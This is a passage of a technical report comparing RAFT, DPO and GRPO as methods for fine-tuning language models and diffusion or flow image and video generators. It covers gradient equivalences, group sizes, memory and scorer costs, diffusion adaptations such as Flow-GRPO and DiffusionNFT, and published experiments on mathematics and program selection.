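|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, one correct output kept | 3.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| RAFT, every correct output kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| DPO, one random correct–wrong pair | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

Keeping every correct output gives easy prompts more training examples, but each example moves the success rate less, and the two effects cancel. Keeping only one correct output per prompt gives rare successes much more influence. DPO gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts than GRPO does, because any group with both correct and incorrect outputs supplies one pair with the same initial weight, whatever the ratio of correct to incorrect.

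### Where the equivalence stops

The match requires using the log-probability of each whole output. The original GRPO breaks it by dividing each output's term by that output's length, although the pairwise form still holds for length-averaged gradients. DAPO keeps the match because it averages over all tokens in the group, which scales every output by the same number. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes DAPO's averaging as standard in common training packages.

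Clipping must also be inactive, as it is when the trainer makes one update per batch. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) keeps clipping in the pairwise formula, where the upper limit applies to the correct output and the lower limit to the wrong one. After several updates on one batch, GRPO may therefore get a gradient from only one output in a pair, whereas DPO's shrinking weight always applies equally to both.

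DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy learns to separate it, so its updates concentrate on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. GRPO gives every pair in a group the same weight, however well the policy already separates it.

With graded scores, GRPO's step is still a sum over pairs because its weights on the outputs sum to zero, but each pair's weight is now proportional to its score gap. The six pairs in the four-sample example have gaps of 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the pair with the best and worst outputs gets 32% of the total weight under GRPO and all of it under DPO.

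Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, add to GRPO a DPO loss over every pair whose score gap exceeds a margin. They argue that GRPO wastes information by reducing up to about K² comparisons to K weights, but any weighted sum over pairs does the same, including theirs. With a margin of 0.2, only the pair 0.6 and 0.5 drops out of the example. Each middle output then wins one comparison and loses one, so the extra term starts with weights in the ratio −3, 0, 0, 3, the same pattern as a single best-against-worst pair. The term's contribution is to give more weight, as DPO does, to pairs that the policy has not yet separated. On GSM8K, the task they trained on, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. On six other mathematics benchmarks it rose by 0.2 to 5.6 points across three models, so the extra term may help with transfer to new problems.

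The age of the samples matters most in practice. In Truong and colleagues' theorem, the DPO gradient matches the direction of the GRPO gradient only on pairs from the same fresh group of samples. The theorem therefore doesn't support their conclusion that DPO keeps GRPO's direction while avoiding repeated sampling from the current policy. On old samples, the gradient of log p no longer averages to zero, so the argument about expected directions fails. Their own method samples four new outputs per prompt from the current policy.

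Their experiments also show that a shared direction can still lead to different results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers questions using search and other tools. Plain DPO reached 61.6% on Bamboogle, a set of search questions, and 30.0% on AIME 2024. Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such agents, reached 69.6% and 40.0%. Their full method, which adds comparisons between matching steps of the two outputs and puts more weight on hard pairs, reached 81.6% and 50.0%.

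### GRPO with groups of two

With K = 2 and an exact checker, a group contributes no gradient if both samples get the same reward. Otherwise, the correct sample gets a weight of 1 and the incorrect one −1, which is online DPO without the reference model or the shrinking weight. The standard deviation of the rewards in a mixed pair is always 0.5, so GRPO also matches Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor.

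Wu and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", tested whether such small groups are enough. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on sets of about 7,500 mathematics questions, with groups of 2 and of 16. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the outputs (0.15 million against 1.2 million) and 21% of the training time. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy was about one point lower with groups of two, and the improvement over the untrained models was 94% as large as with groups of 16. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the improvement was 85% as large.

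The runs also differed in batch size and learning rate. Those with groups of two used 256 prompts per batch and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, while those with groups of 16 used 32 prompts and 1 × 10⁻⁶. Both used 512 outputs per update, but the small-group runs made an eighth as many updates. The experiment shows that many prompts with two outputs each can work nearly as well as fewer prompts with 16, which is useful to anyone paying for generation, but it doesn't show that two outputs per prompt would do as well with everything else fixed.

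The obvious worry about groups of two is that they will rarely include a correct answer to a hard question. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of samples, groups of two are at least as likely to find a correct answer as larger groups, if the policy never gets worse. But in their main experiment, both versions made ten passes through the data, so groups of two drew 20 outputs per question and groups of 16 drew 160. If the success rate stayed at 1%, the chance of ever finding a correct answer would be 18% with groups of two and 80% with groups of 16. In a longer run that replaced pairs with equal rewards with new samples, groups of two overtook groups of 16 in less time. The tests covered only right-or-wrong rewards. With graded scores, a group of two would give weights of 1 and −1 to any two outputs with different scores, however small the difference.

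Other work suggests that the best group size depends on whether prompts or compute are scarcer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. Models learned the most from a given number of distinct prompts with groups of 32, but smaller groups were better when the computing budget was low. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) measured how many independent directions a group's gradients contain. It found about two for groups of 2, 4 and 8, although a group of 8 could have contained seven. Models still learned faster with larger groups, which fits the pairwise picture, since extra outputs mainly improve the estimate of the same contrast.

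### Models in memory

A frozen 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. Training it takes about 112 GB in a common set-up, because the trainer also stores gradients, two running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. All three methods train only the policy, while PPO also trains a critic.

The methods differ more in which frozen models they keep in memory. RAFT can load the policy and the scorer one after the other. Offline DPO needs only the policy during training if the developer has saved the reference model's log-probabilities. Online DPO and GRPO usually keep a second copy of the policy for fast generation, plus the scorer if it is a neural network. Online DPO also needs the reference model, while GRPO needs it only with a KL term. Li and colleagues dropped the KL term from LaViDa-R1 and mixed in supervised training instead to prevent collapse.

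### Counting scorer calls

Suppose each method makes 480 updates with 128 prompts per update and K = 8. RAFT samples 2,048 prompts per round and trains on the winners twice. Offline DPO samples 20,480 prompts once and trains on the resulting pairs three times. GRPO and semi-online DPO use each output for one update. Semi-online DPO refreshes its generator every 10 updates.

| | Outputs scored per refresh | Refreshes | Total scorer calls | Outputs trained on per update |
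|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 16,384 | 15 | 245,760 | 128 |
| GRPO | 1,024 | 480 | 491,520 | 1,024 |
| Offline DPO | 163,840 | 1 | 163,840 | 256 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10,240 | 48 | 491,520 | 256 |

The four methods differ in scorer calls only because some reuse groups more than others. If each used every group once, all four would make 491,520 calls. GRPO could halve its total by making two updates per batch, with clipping to limit the drift. Dynamic sampling would instead raise GRPO's total to about 880,000 if 44% of groups were silent. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes a related waste at a fixed K, where easy prompts get more outputs than they need while hard ones may yield no correct output.

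A score stays valid for its output, but becomes less useful for training as the policy improves. Training on a RAFT winner that scored 0.9 moves the policy towards a below-average output once the policy averages 0.95. An old GRPO group has a baseline too low for the current policy, so training on it can reinforce outputs that are now below average. A DPO pair is still ordered correctly, but may concern mistakes the policy no longer makes.

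The number of refreshes also limits how much parallel computing can help. Within a refresh, all the outputs can be scored at once, but the next refresh can't start until training on the current one is done. If one scoring call takes ten minutes, as it does with some protein tools, then even with unlimited machines the waits for scores would total 80 hours over a full GRPO run, 8 hours for semi-online DPO, two and a half hours for RAFT, and ten minutes for offline DPO. GRPO runs can shorten the wait by generating and scoring the next batches during training, but those samples then come from a slightly older version of the model.

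## Carrying the methods over to diffusion and flow models

Most image and video generators, and many models that design molecules, are diffusion or flow-matching models. They start from random noise and turn it into an output over many small steps. A scorer can rate their finished outputs as usual, but log p(y|x) is too expensive to compute, so RAFT, GRPO and DPO each need a substitute. The substitutes differ widely in cost and noise. (Some image models generate tokens instead, and for those the methods carry over unchanged.)

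### Generating by removing noise

To train a flow-matching model, the trainer takes a finished output y, such as an image stored as a long list of numbers, and mixes it with Gaussian noise n:

y_t = (1 − t) · y + t · n

The noise level t runs from 0 (the clean output) to 1 (pure noise). As t rises, the mixture moves in the direction n − y, which is called the velocity. The network receives y_t, t and the prompt x, and predicts this velocity. The denoising loss is its squared error:

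ℓ = ‖ v(y_t, t, x) − (n − y) ‖²

To generate an output, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted velocity until t reaches 0. Most of the experiments below use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open image model with 2.5 billion parameters that takes 40 steps by default. Diffusion models, the older family, work in much the same way, but they mix in noise on a different schedule, and their samplers often add fresh noise at each step.

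A flow model's sampler is random only in its starting noise, so each starting noise leads to exactly one output. The output's probability density is the density of its starting noise, corrected for how much the path stretched or squeezed the space around it. Computing that correction requires, at every step, the rate at which each component of the velocity changes with its own coordinate. SD3.5-M represents a 512 × 512 pixel image by 65,536 numbers, so each step has 65,536 such rates. Kwon, Bai and colleagues (2026), who train flow models to control robots in *JKO-GRPO*, say this calculation takes too much computation for policy-gradient training. If the sampler adds noise along the way, many paths can lead to the same output, and an exact density calculation would have to sum over all of them.

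### The denoising loss as a substitute

RAFT needs the least change because it trains on the selected outputs with the ordinary denoising loss, as Dong and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion. This loss is a reasonable stand-in for −log p(y|x). With suitable weights on the noise levels, it is an upper bound on −log p(y|x), up to a constant, as Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) note in *CANDOR*. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the output's log-probability.

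Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces each of DPO's log-ratios between the policy and the reference model with a difference in denoising loss. The trainer picks a noise level, adds noise to both outputs and runs both models on the results. In the form given in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the loss is

loss = −log σ( −β · k · [ ( ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁺_ref ) − ( ℓ⁻ − ℓ⁻_ref ) ] )

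Here ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the policy's denoising losses on the preferred and rejected outputs, and ℓ⁺_ref and ℓ⁻_ref are the reference model's losses on the same noisy inputs. The factor k is the number of denoising steps times a weight for the noise level. Suppose β · k is 100 and the reference model's loss is 0.20 on both outputs. If the policy's loss is 0.19 on the preferred output and 0.21 on the rejected one, the term in brackets is −0.02, the implied reward gap is 2, and the DPO loss is 0.13.

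This formula relies on several approximations. The derivation replaces the probability of a finished output with the probability of its whole denoising path. Nobody knows which path led to a given image, so Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the finished image to imitate one. A variant called D3PO uses the path the model actually took, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). The derivation then replaces the log-probabilities of the steps with denoising losses.

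The exact loss would apply −log σ once, to a gap that covers all the steps, which requires running the network at every step. Diffusion-DPO instead applies −log σ separately at random noise levels and averages the results. By Jensen's inequality, this average is an upper bound on the path's loss, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. If the implied gap is 4 at one noise level and 0 at another, for example, the loss at the average gap is 0.13, but the average of the two losses is 0.36. Using the bound makes training concentrate on noise levels where the policy does not yet separate the pair.

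Likelihood displacement carries over too. If the policy's loss rises from 0.20 to 0.22 on the preferred output and to 0.24 on the rejected one, the bracket is again −0.02 and the DPO loss is unchanged, even though the policy has become worse at denoising both. This fits the grid-like blurring that Du and colleagues saw in video generators trained with plain DPO.

### A probability for each denoising step

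Two groups adapted GRPO in the same way within a month. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, worked on flow models for images, and *DanceGRPO* (2025) covers both diffusion and flow models, for images and video. Both make the deterministic sampler random. At each step the sampler adds Gaussian noise and adjusts its direction to compensate, so that with small enough steps the distribution at every noise level stays as it was. One step is then

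y_next = m + τ · z

where m is a mean computed from the network's prediction, τ is a standard deviation fixed by the schedule and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The step now has a probability that is easy to compute:

log p( y_next | y_t ) = −‖ y_next − m ‖² / ( 2τ² ) + constant

Summing this over the steps gives the log-probability of the whole path from its starting noise, just as summing over tokens gives the log-probability of a reply. DDPO had already treated denoising steps as separate decisions in 2023. Flow-GRPO treats each step as GRPO treats a token, with the same ratios and clipping. At each step, the KL divergence from the reference model is ‖ m − m_ref ‖² / ( 2τ² ).

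Liu and colleagues found that when they added too little noise, the outputs in a group were too similar and the reward rose slowly. Too much noise degraded the images so badly that every reward was zero and training failed.

The formula in *Flow-GRPO* divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, but Lee, Kim and Choi report that its code divides by the whole batch's standard deviation. This avoids GRPO's problem of inflating tiny score differences within a group.

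Training diffusion and flow models with these methods takes more compute, mainly because it needs more network passes. A language model's trainer can process all the tokens of a finished reply in one pass, but a denoising path needs a separate pass for each step. With 24 images per prompt and 10 steps, sampling takes 240 passes, and training on every step takes another 240, each with a backward pass. The trainer also has to store all the intermediate states.

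Liu and colleagues sampled with 10 steps during training and returned to 40 for the final model. Training reached the same reward more than four times faster on all three of their tasks. The 10-step images had shifted colours and blurred details, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better. Using 5 steps brought no consistent further gain.

### One reward for every step

All the steps on a path get the same advantage, like the tokens of a reply, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. The gradient of a step's log-probability moves the mean m in the direction of z, the random nudge that the step received, so an above-average image reinforces even the nudges that made it worse. The harmful nudges average out over many samples, but until then they add noise to the gradient.

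A scorer that could rate unfinished images would help. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) builds one from SD3.5-M itself, since a diffusion model can already interpret noisy images. Its version of GRPO samples several candidates for the next step from the same state, scores them at once and computes each one's advantage relative to the group. Standard GRPO needed 2.5 times as many training steps and ended with a lower reward. That reward came from the same learned scorer that guided training, so the result is stronger evidence of faster optimisation than of better images. The method also requires a scorer that can rate unfinished outputs, which physics simulations and answer checkers usually cannot do.

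TempFlow-GRPO adds randomness only at selected steps and finishes each path deterministically, so differences in the final reward can be traced to a known step. This requires no change to the scorer, but the extra continuations have to be generated and scored.

Clipping also works less well than it does for text. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, show that if training moves the mean by a vector d, the log of the importance ratio for a sampled step is

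log ratio = z · d / τ − ‖ d ‖² / ( 2τ² )

The first term is noise that averages zero, and the second is minus the KL divergence between the old and new policies at that step. For small updates, the noise is much larger. If d is a fifth as long as τ, the KL divergence is 0.02, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, about one step in six would be past its limit and stop contributing to the update, even though the policy had moved equally far at every step. Flow-DPPO computes the KL divergence directly from the two means, which takes almost no extra compute, and blocks an update only if the divergence is over a threshold and the update would increase it further. Ping and colleagues report higher rewards and stable training over several passes through each batch, a setting where ratio clipping got worse.

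### Weighting the training loss instead

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) does away with step probabilities. It uses −ℓ as a stand-in for the log-probability of the finished output and multiplies it by the output's advantage A. In the notation used here, the loss is

loss = A · ℓ + β · ‖ v − v_ref ‖²

where v_ref is the reference model's velocity. In the four-sample example, the advantages of −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 now weight denoising losses. This is the common formula from the comparison of the three updates, with −ℓ in place of log p(y|x), and giving the outputs the weights 0, 0, 0 and 1 without the second term gives RAFT.

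Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, explain why such a loss should be less noisy than Flow-GRPO's and use less compute and memory. The trainer adds new noise to the finished output, so it doesn't need to store the path that produced it and can generate with any sampler, including fast deterministic ones. The training target also points directly to the finished output, whereas Flow-GRPO's points to the next intermediate state, which includes the random noise added at that step.

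DiffusionNFT, from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), is closely related. It subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by a constant and clips the result to between −1 and 1. If the constant is 0.5, the four samples get weights w of −0.7, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The original loss trains two blends of the policy and an older copy of it, one towards good outputs and one towards bad ones. Choi and colleagues expand it and find that, apart from constants, it equals

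loss = w · ℓ + ( c − w ) · ‖ v − v_old ‖²

where v_old is the velocity of the sampling model, a slowly updated average of past policies, and c is a positive constant.

The second term makes negative weights safe. For a single output, the loss is lowest at

v = v_old + ( w / c ) · ( n − y − v_old )

With c = 1, the output that scored 0.9 pulls the velocity 70% of the way from v_old to its own target, and the output that scored 0.2 pushes it equally far in the opposite direction. The two coefficients always add up to c, so the loss has a minimum. In AWM, β is fixed, and if an output's advantage is below −β, its loss keeps falling as the velocity moves further from the target.

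Zheng and colleagues found that rewards collapsed almost at once when they removed the part of the loss that handles bad outputs. They contrast this with language models, for which training on good outputs alone is a strong baseline. But their ablation favors good outputs much less strongly than RAFT does. With c = 1, it would weight the four samples' denoising losses by 0.15, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.85, so the policy would train largely on its own average and poor outputs. When Liu and colleagues trained on only the best of 24 images, the reward rose over time. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against RAFT for diffusion models.

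The speed at which the sampling model is updated also affects stability. When the policy was copied into it after every iteration, training progressed quickly at first and then collapsed. Very slow updates kept training stable but took too long. Zheng and colleagues therefore start with quick updates and slow them down as training goes on.

### Reward Score Matching

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) brings many of these methods under one objective. It starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, p_ref · exp( r/β ) / Z, and extends it to noisy intermediate states. These states have no reward yet, so the formula uses each state's value V in place of r. V reflects the rewards of the outputs the state could still become.

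A diffusion model in effect learns the gradient of log p(y_t) with respect to the noisy image itself, a quantity also called the score. Taking this gradient of the optimal policy removes Z, which does not depend on the image, and leaves

optimal score = reference score + ( 1/β ) · ∇V(y_t)

Fine-tuning then means fitting the policy's score to the reference model's score plus a correction based on ∇V. In this view, methods differ in how they estimate ∇V, how strongly they apply it at each noise level, and how they limit movement away from the previous policy.

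If the scorer is differentiable, a trainer can estimate ∇V from the reward's gradient. With a non-differentiable scorer, the trainer adds a random nudge z, finishes the output, multiplies its reward by z and averages over samples. Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and DDPO all do this, and Lee and colleagues list them as instances of the same method. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, especially in the last steps, when little noise remains in the image. In a two-dimensional test problem with a known answer, this estimate needed far more samples than gradient-based estimates. Subtracting the average reward reduced the error without requiring extra samples.

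This suggests that compute should go to the steps where it helps most. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in work on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, covering video, speech, 3D objects and robot control. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, several variants of the method amount to different choices of step weights or numbers of continuations. They modified TempFlow-GRPO, which samples the same number of continuations at every step it trains, to sample more at the steps with noisier estimates. They stopped training on one late step because its estimates remained too noisy and clipping removed too much of its update.

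The best allocation depends on the reward. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image has the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. Early denoising steps mostly determine these properties, so the team concentrated the continuations there for this reward. SD3.5-M reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with about a fifth of the training compute reported for TempFlow-GRPO. That ratio is a rough estimate because the team read the baseline off a published graph instead of rerunning it.

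Reward Score Matching does not cover Diffusion-DPO, which learns from pairs, and it covers DiffusionNFT only approximately. Choi and colleagues' weighted loss covers DiffusionNFT and AWM exactly, but its targets differ from those of Flow-GRPO.

### Speed, reward and stability in practice

The appendix of *Flow-GRPO* has the most direct comparison of the three update rules on a flow model. Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M with 24 images per group on two rewards, GenEval and PickScore (a learned scorer of human preference). One version was trained on the best image in each group, one used online DPO on the best and worst, and one used Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO did best by a wide margin on both rewards, and online DPO came second. DPO could collapse when β was very small.

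However, the "online" versions of RAFT and DPO updated their sampling model only every 40 steps, so they were semi-online in this report's terms. Flow-GRPO sampled from a current or very recent policy. Fresher samples may therefore explain some of Flow-GRPO's lead, although semi-online DPO did about as well as online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' language-model runs.

Zheng and colleagues compared DiffusionNFT with Flow-GRPO on SD3.5-M, also with groups of 24. DiffusionNFT reached a given reward 3 to 25 times faster in wall-clock time across four rewards. On GenEval it scored 0.98 after about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. Besides the loss, the runs differed in that DiffusionNFT used a deterministic sampler and trained without classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two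 outputs. Guidance roughly doubles the number of network evaluations. DiffusionNFT also started from a lower GenEval score, because the untrained model scored 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it.

AWM did less well in the text-rendering results that Choi and colleagues collected for SD3.5-M. The reward in this task is how accurately a text-recognition program reads the requested words in the image. AWM scored 0.80, Flow-GRPO 0.92 and DiffusionNFT 0.93. Choi and colleagues' own method, which keeps the weighted loss but leaves open the choice of weights and anchor (v_ref or v_old above), scored 0.95. Most of these numbers come from an earlier paper, and the gap between AWM and DiffusionNFT probably depends heavily on settings, since their losses are so similar.

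Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their reward combined learned scores for text alignment, motion quality and human preference with a measure of how much motion the video contains.

| | VBench overall | GPU-hours per 256 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without guidance | 76.0 | |
| Untrained, with guidance | 83.1 | |
| Flow-GRPO | 75.9 | 13.5 |
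| DanceGRPO | 79.5 | 14.5 |
| DiffusionNFT | 83.0 | not given |
| Choi and colleagues' method | 84.1 | 5.8 |

The compute figures are estimated from measured timings and include sampling, scoring and training. A reduction of about 2.5-fold per video is plausible, since the weighted loss allows faster sampling and trains on fewer noise levels. The paper also reports an 11.8-fold reduction in total compute relative to DanceGRPO, but much of that comes from comparing 90 iterations with 220 larger ones.

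The quality scores are harder to interpret. DanceGRPO's scores come from another paper with its own protocol, which used groups of 16. Flow-GRPO ended no better than the untrained model, so that run may have been poorly tuned. Ordinary guidance alone brings the untrained model to within about a point of the best result. The choice of reward also mattered more than the choice between the two leading methods. Adding the movement measure raised the overall score of Choi and colleagues' method, which led DiffusionNFT by 1.2 points, by 3.7 points.

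In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences by running Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT with shared code for sampling, scoring and evaluation. They used versions of SD3.5-M and Wan2.1 that generate in a few large steps, so sampling takes much less compute. Such models predict an average velocity over an interval, so the losses need adapting, as *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) does for DiffusionNFT. In a test on images, all three methods did worse when applied without changes.

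When the reward's gradient was available and practical to compute, methods that used it were the most effective. Otherwise, versions of DiffusionNFT generally reached high rewards in the fewest iterations, though each iteration sometimes took more compute. Some variants of AWM and DiffusionNFT train a second network to estimate the velocity at a single noise level. These variants ran faster per iteration on images but slower on video, and they often lost more quality on tests other than the training reward.

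## Experiments with exact checkers

An exact checker makes few scoring mistakes, so if two methods train on the same problems with the same checker, most of the difference in their results comes from the training. This includes the update rule, but also how fresh the samples are, how long the model may reason and how carefully each team tuned each method, all of which vary across published comparisons. Those comparisons disagree about whether RAFT nearly matches GRPO or falls far behind it.

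### Mathematics with four samples per problem

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 math problems with known answers. Each round used 1,024 problems, with four samples per problem and at most 4,096 tokens per sample. The table shows average accuracy (%) on three benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

| Method | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 3B |
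|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not given |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ never trains on a wrong answer, yet it came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model. The team tuned each method and reported one result for each without repeating runs, so gaps this small could be due to chance. Iterative DPO's low score is weak evidence against DPO, because those runs used a different codebase.

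RAFT++ was ahead of GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++'s entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens, also fell much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues conclude that failed samples help the policy keep exploring. But raising RAFT++'s clipping limit also kept its outputs more varied, so failed samples aren't the only way to maintain exploration.

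To find out why GRPO works, the team started from Reinforce, the plain policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and no baseline. They changed one thing at a time on the Llama model. Dropping prompts whose four answers were all wrong raised training reward substantially, while dropping only those whose answers were all correct did little. Dropping both kinds, a version the team named Reinforce-Rej, gave slightly better results and a steadier entropy. Also dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes mostly from ignoring prompts with no correct answer.

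Such prompts can do harm because their answers provide little information about the right direction. As noted earlier, on fresh samples the average gradient of wrong outputs points exactly opposite to that of correct ones. The two averages cancel when weighted by how often each kind of output occurs, so if the policy's success rate on a problem is q, the average gradient of wrong outputs is q/(1 − q) times as long as that of correct ones. At a success rate of 1%, it is only 1/99 as long. Pushing wrong answers down still helps on average, but the individual gradients don't shrink in the same way, so a group of four wrong answers on a very hard problem adds almost nothing but noise.

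The harm from all-wrong groups depends on the choice of rewards. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, these groups would contribute nothing to Reinforce. One of the ablations also fits the filtering explanation badly. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the contribution of all-wrong and all-correct groups, the same ones Reinforce-Rej filters out. Yet this version raised the KL divergence and did not improve the reward. If filtering fully explained the gains, it should have helped about as much as Reinforce-Rej. The evidence consists of single training curves on one small model, and it is stronger for the claim that all-wrong groups hurt Reinforce than for any explanation of why GRPO works well.

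### Picking the correct program

Models that judge code without running it gave a very different result. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) gave a model a programming problem and two to five candidate programs, exactly one of which passed every test. The model reasoned at length, then named one program, and received a reward of 1 if it was the correct one. The checker is therefore exact, even though the model is trained to be a scorer for other models.

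The team trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 50,000 lists, in which each wrong program passed at most half of the tests. All methods made 781 updates. GRPO and RAFT sampled 16 answers per list and resampled after every update, while DPO trained offline on pairs. An appendix adds supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers from DPO's dataset, which completes a two-by-two design. The table shows the average percentage of correct choices on four test sets, where random guessing would score 32.1%.

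| | Fresh samples | Learns from failures | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | Cost per step at 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | no | no | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 | not given |
| DPO | no | yes | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 | $7.09 |
| RAFT | yes | no | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 | $12.91 |
| GRPO | yes | yes | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 | $36.99 |

GRPO beat RAFT by 12.1, 12.3 and 13.3 points at the three model sizes. Its lead over DPO shrank from 23.3 points at the smallest size to 6.7 at the largest. At 14B, the two methods that learn from failures beat their counterparts that don't by 13 to 15 points, while the two that use fresh samples beat theirs by 7 to 9. On this task, a large model therefore gains more from learning from failures than from using fresh samples.

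DPO's figure includes the cost of building its dataset. Over 781 steps at 14B, the totals were about $28,900 for GRPO, $10,100 for RAFT and $5,500 for DPO. DPO was both cheaper and better than RAFT at this size. At 1.5B, DPO cost more than RAFT ($5.95 per step against $4.17) and did not perform better. The team also ran a semi-online GRPO with four updates per batch, which scored 75.3 at 14B and cost $31 per step. This was worse value than DPO, although Lanchantin and colleagues had found semi-online training about as good as online training on mathematics.

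These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of fresh sampling. DPO and GRPO have different losses, and DPO's dataset came from models of several sizes, with the wrong answers split evenly among them. For the 1.5B model, most of those wrong answers came from larger models, so its large deficit may come from training on other models' outputs as well as on old outputs.

### Unfinished answers and unstable RAFT

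The smallest models often failed to give an answer at all. The scoring counts a reply as wrong if a program cannot read a choice from it. At 1.5B, this was true of 27% of RAFT's replies and 57% of DPO's, but under 1% of GRPO's. DPO's model often fell into text that never ended. Dividing each score by the share of readable replies gives a rough accuracy among those that did contain a choice:

| | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
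|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| RAFT | 44% | 62% | 69% |
| GRPO | 45% | 70% | 84% |

By this measure, RAFT and GRPO are level at 1.5B and 15 points apart at 14B. The uncorrected gap, which is nearly constant across sizes, therefore comes from unfinished answers in the smallest model and worse choices in the largest. The correction is rough because the unreadable replies may have come from harder lists. Still, it suggests that small models need fresh samples and failures mainly to learn to finish their answers. GRPO's reward also included a penalty of −1 for a badly formatted answer and another for running too long. RAFT can't use such penalties because it discards every failure.

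RAFT has a different problem at larger sizes. Its training reward rose steadily at 1.5B but levelled off and even fell in the larger models, while GRPO's kept rising. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried three versions of RAFT at 14B. Training on every correct answer scored 51.2. Adding RAFT++'s importance ratios and clipping brought this to 60.4, and keeping at most five correct answers per list brought it to 67.2, the figure in the main comparison. They explain that a large model answers many lists correctly almost every time, so easy lists fill the training batch and the model overfits to them.

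The formula for wrong and correct gradients supports this. At a success rate of 95%, the average gradient of a wrong answer is 19 times as long as that of a correct one. RAFT then discards the few informative wrong answers and trains on many nearly uninformative correct ones, each with a weight of 1. GRPO ignores all-correct groups and gives a rare failure a large negative weight. RAFT should therefore have more trouble as the policy improves or the model grows, and the reward curves show this.

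The RAFT++ result is puzzling because its ratios and clipping have no effect when the trainer makes one update per batch. If both runs resampled after every update, the nine-point gap between them must come from another setting or from chance. The team had no budget to repeat runs with different random seeds.

### Why the two studies disagree

Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO, while Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that RAFT scored about 13 points below GRPO. The studies differ in at least seven ways, and nobody has varied all of them separately.

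The task is a likely cause. A model that guesses at random picks the right program 32% of the time, so about five of its 16 answers are correct by luck. RAFT trains on those answers just as it does on well-reasoned ones. Guesses rarely solve mathematics problems, so correct solutions there are better evidence of sound reasoning. Lucky guesses make RAFT's updates noisier than GRPO's, because GRPO subtracts whatever the successes and failures have in common. The guesses don't bias either method's updates on average, because guessing is no more common among successes than among failures.

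The starting model also matters. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated the comparison with Olmo3-7B, GRPO scored 76.1 and RAFT 70.7. This 5.4-point gap is less than half the gap they found with their main 7B model, a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Xiong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained extensively on mathematics, and almost any sensible method more than doubled its score.

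Reasoning length could also widen the gap. Venkatkrishna and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens in their main comparison, four times as many as Xiong and colleagues. A longer answer can contain more bad steps before it reaches a correct choice, and RAFT trains the model to imitate all of them. At 14B, GRPO fell from 80.5 to 62.7 when the limit during training was 4,096 tokens, so length mattered more than the choice between GRPO and RAFT. But the team ran no RAFT model at the shorter limit, so it is unknown whether the gap between the methods would have changed.

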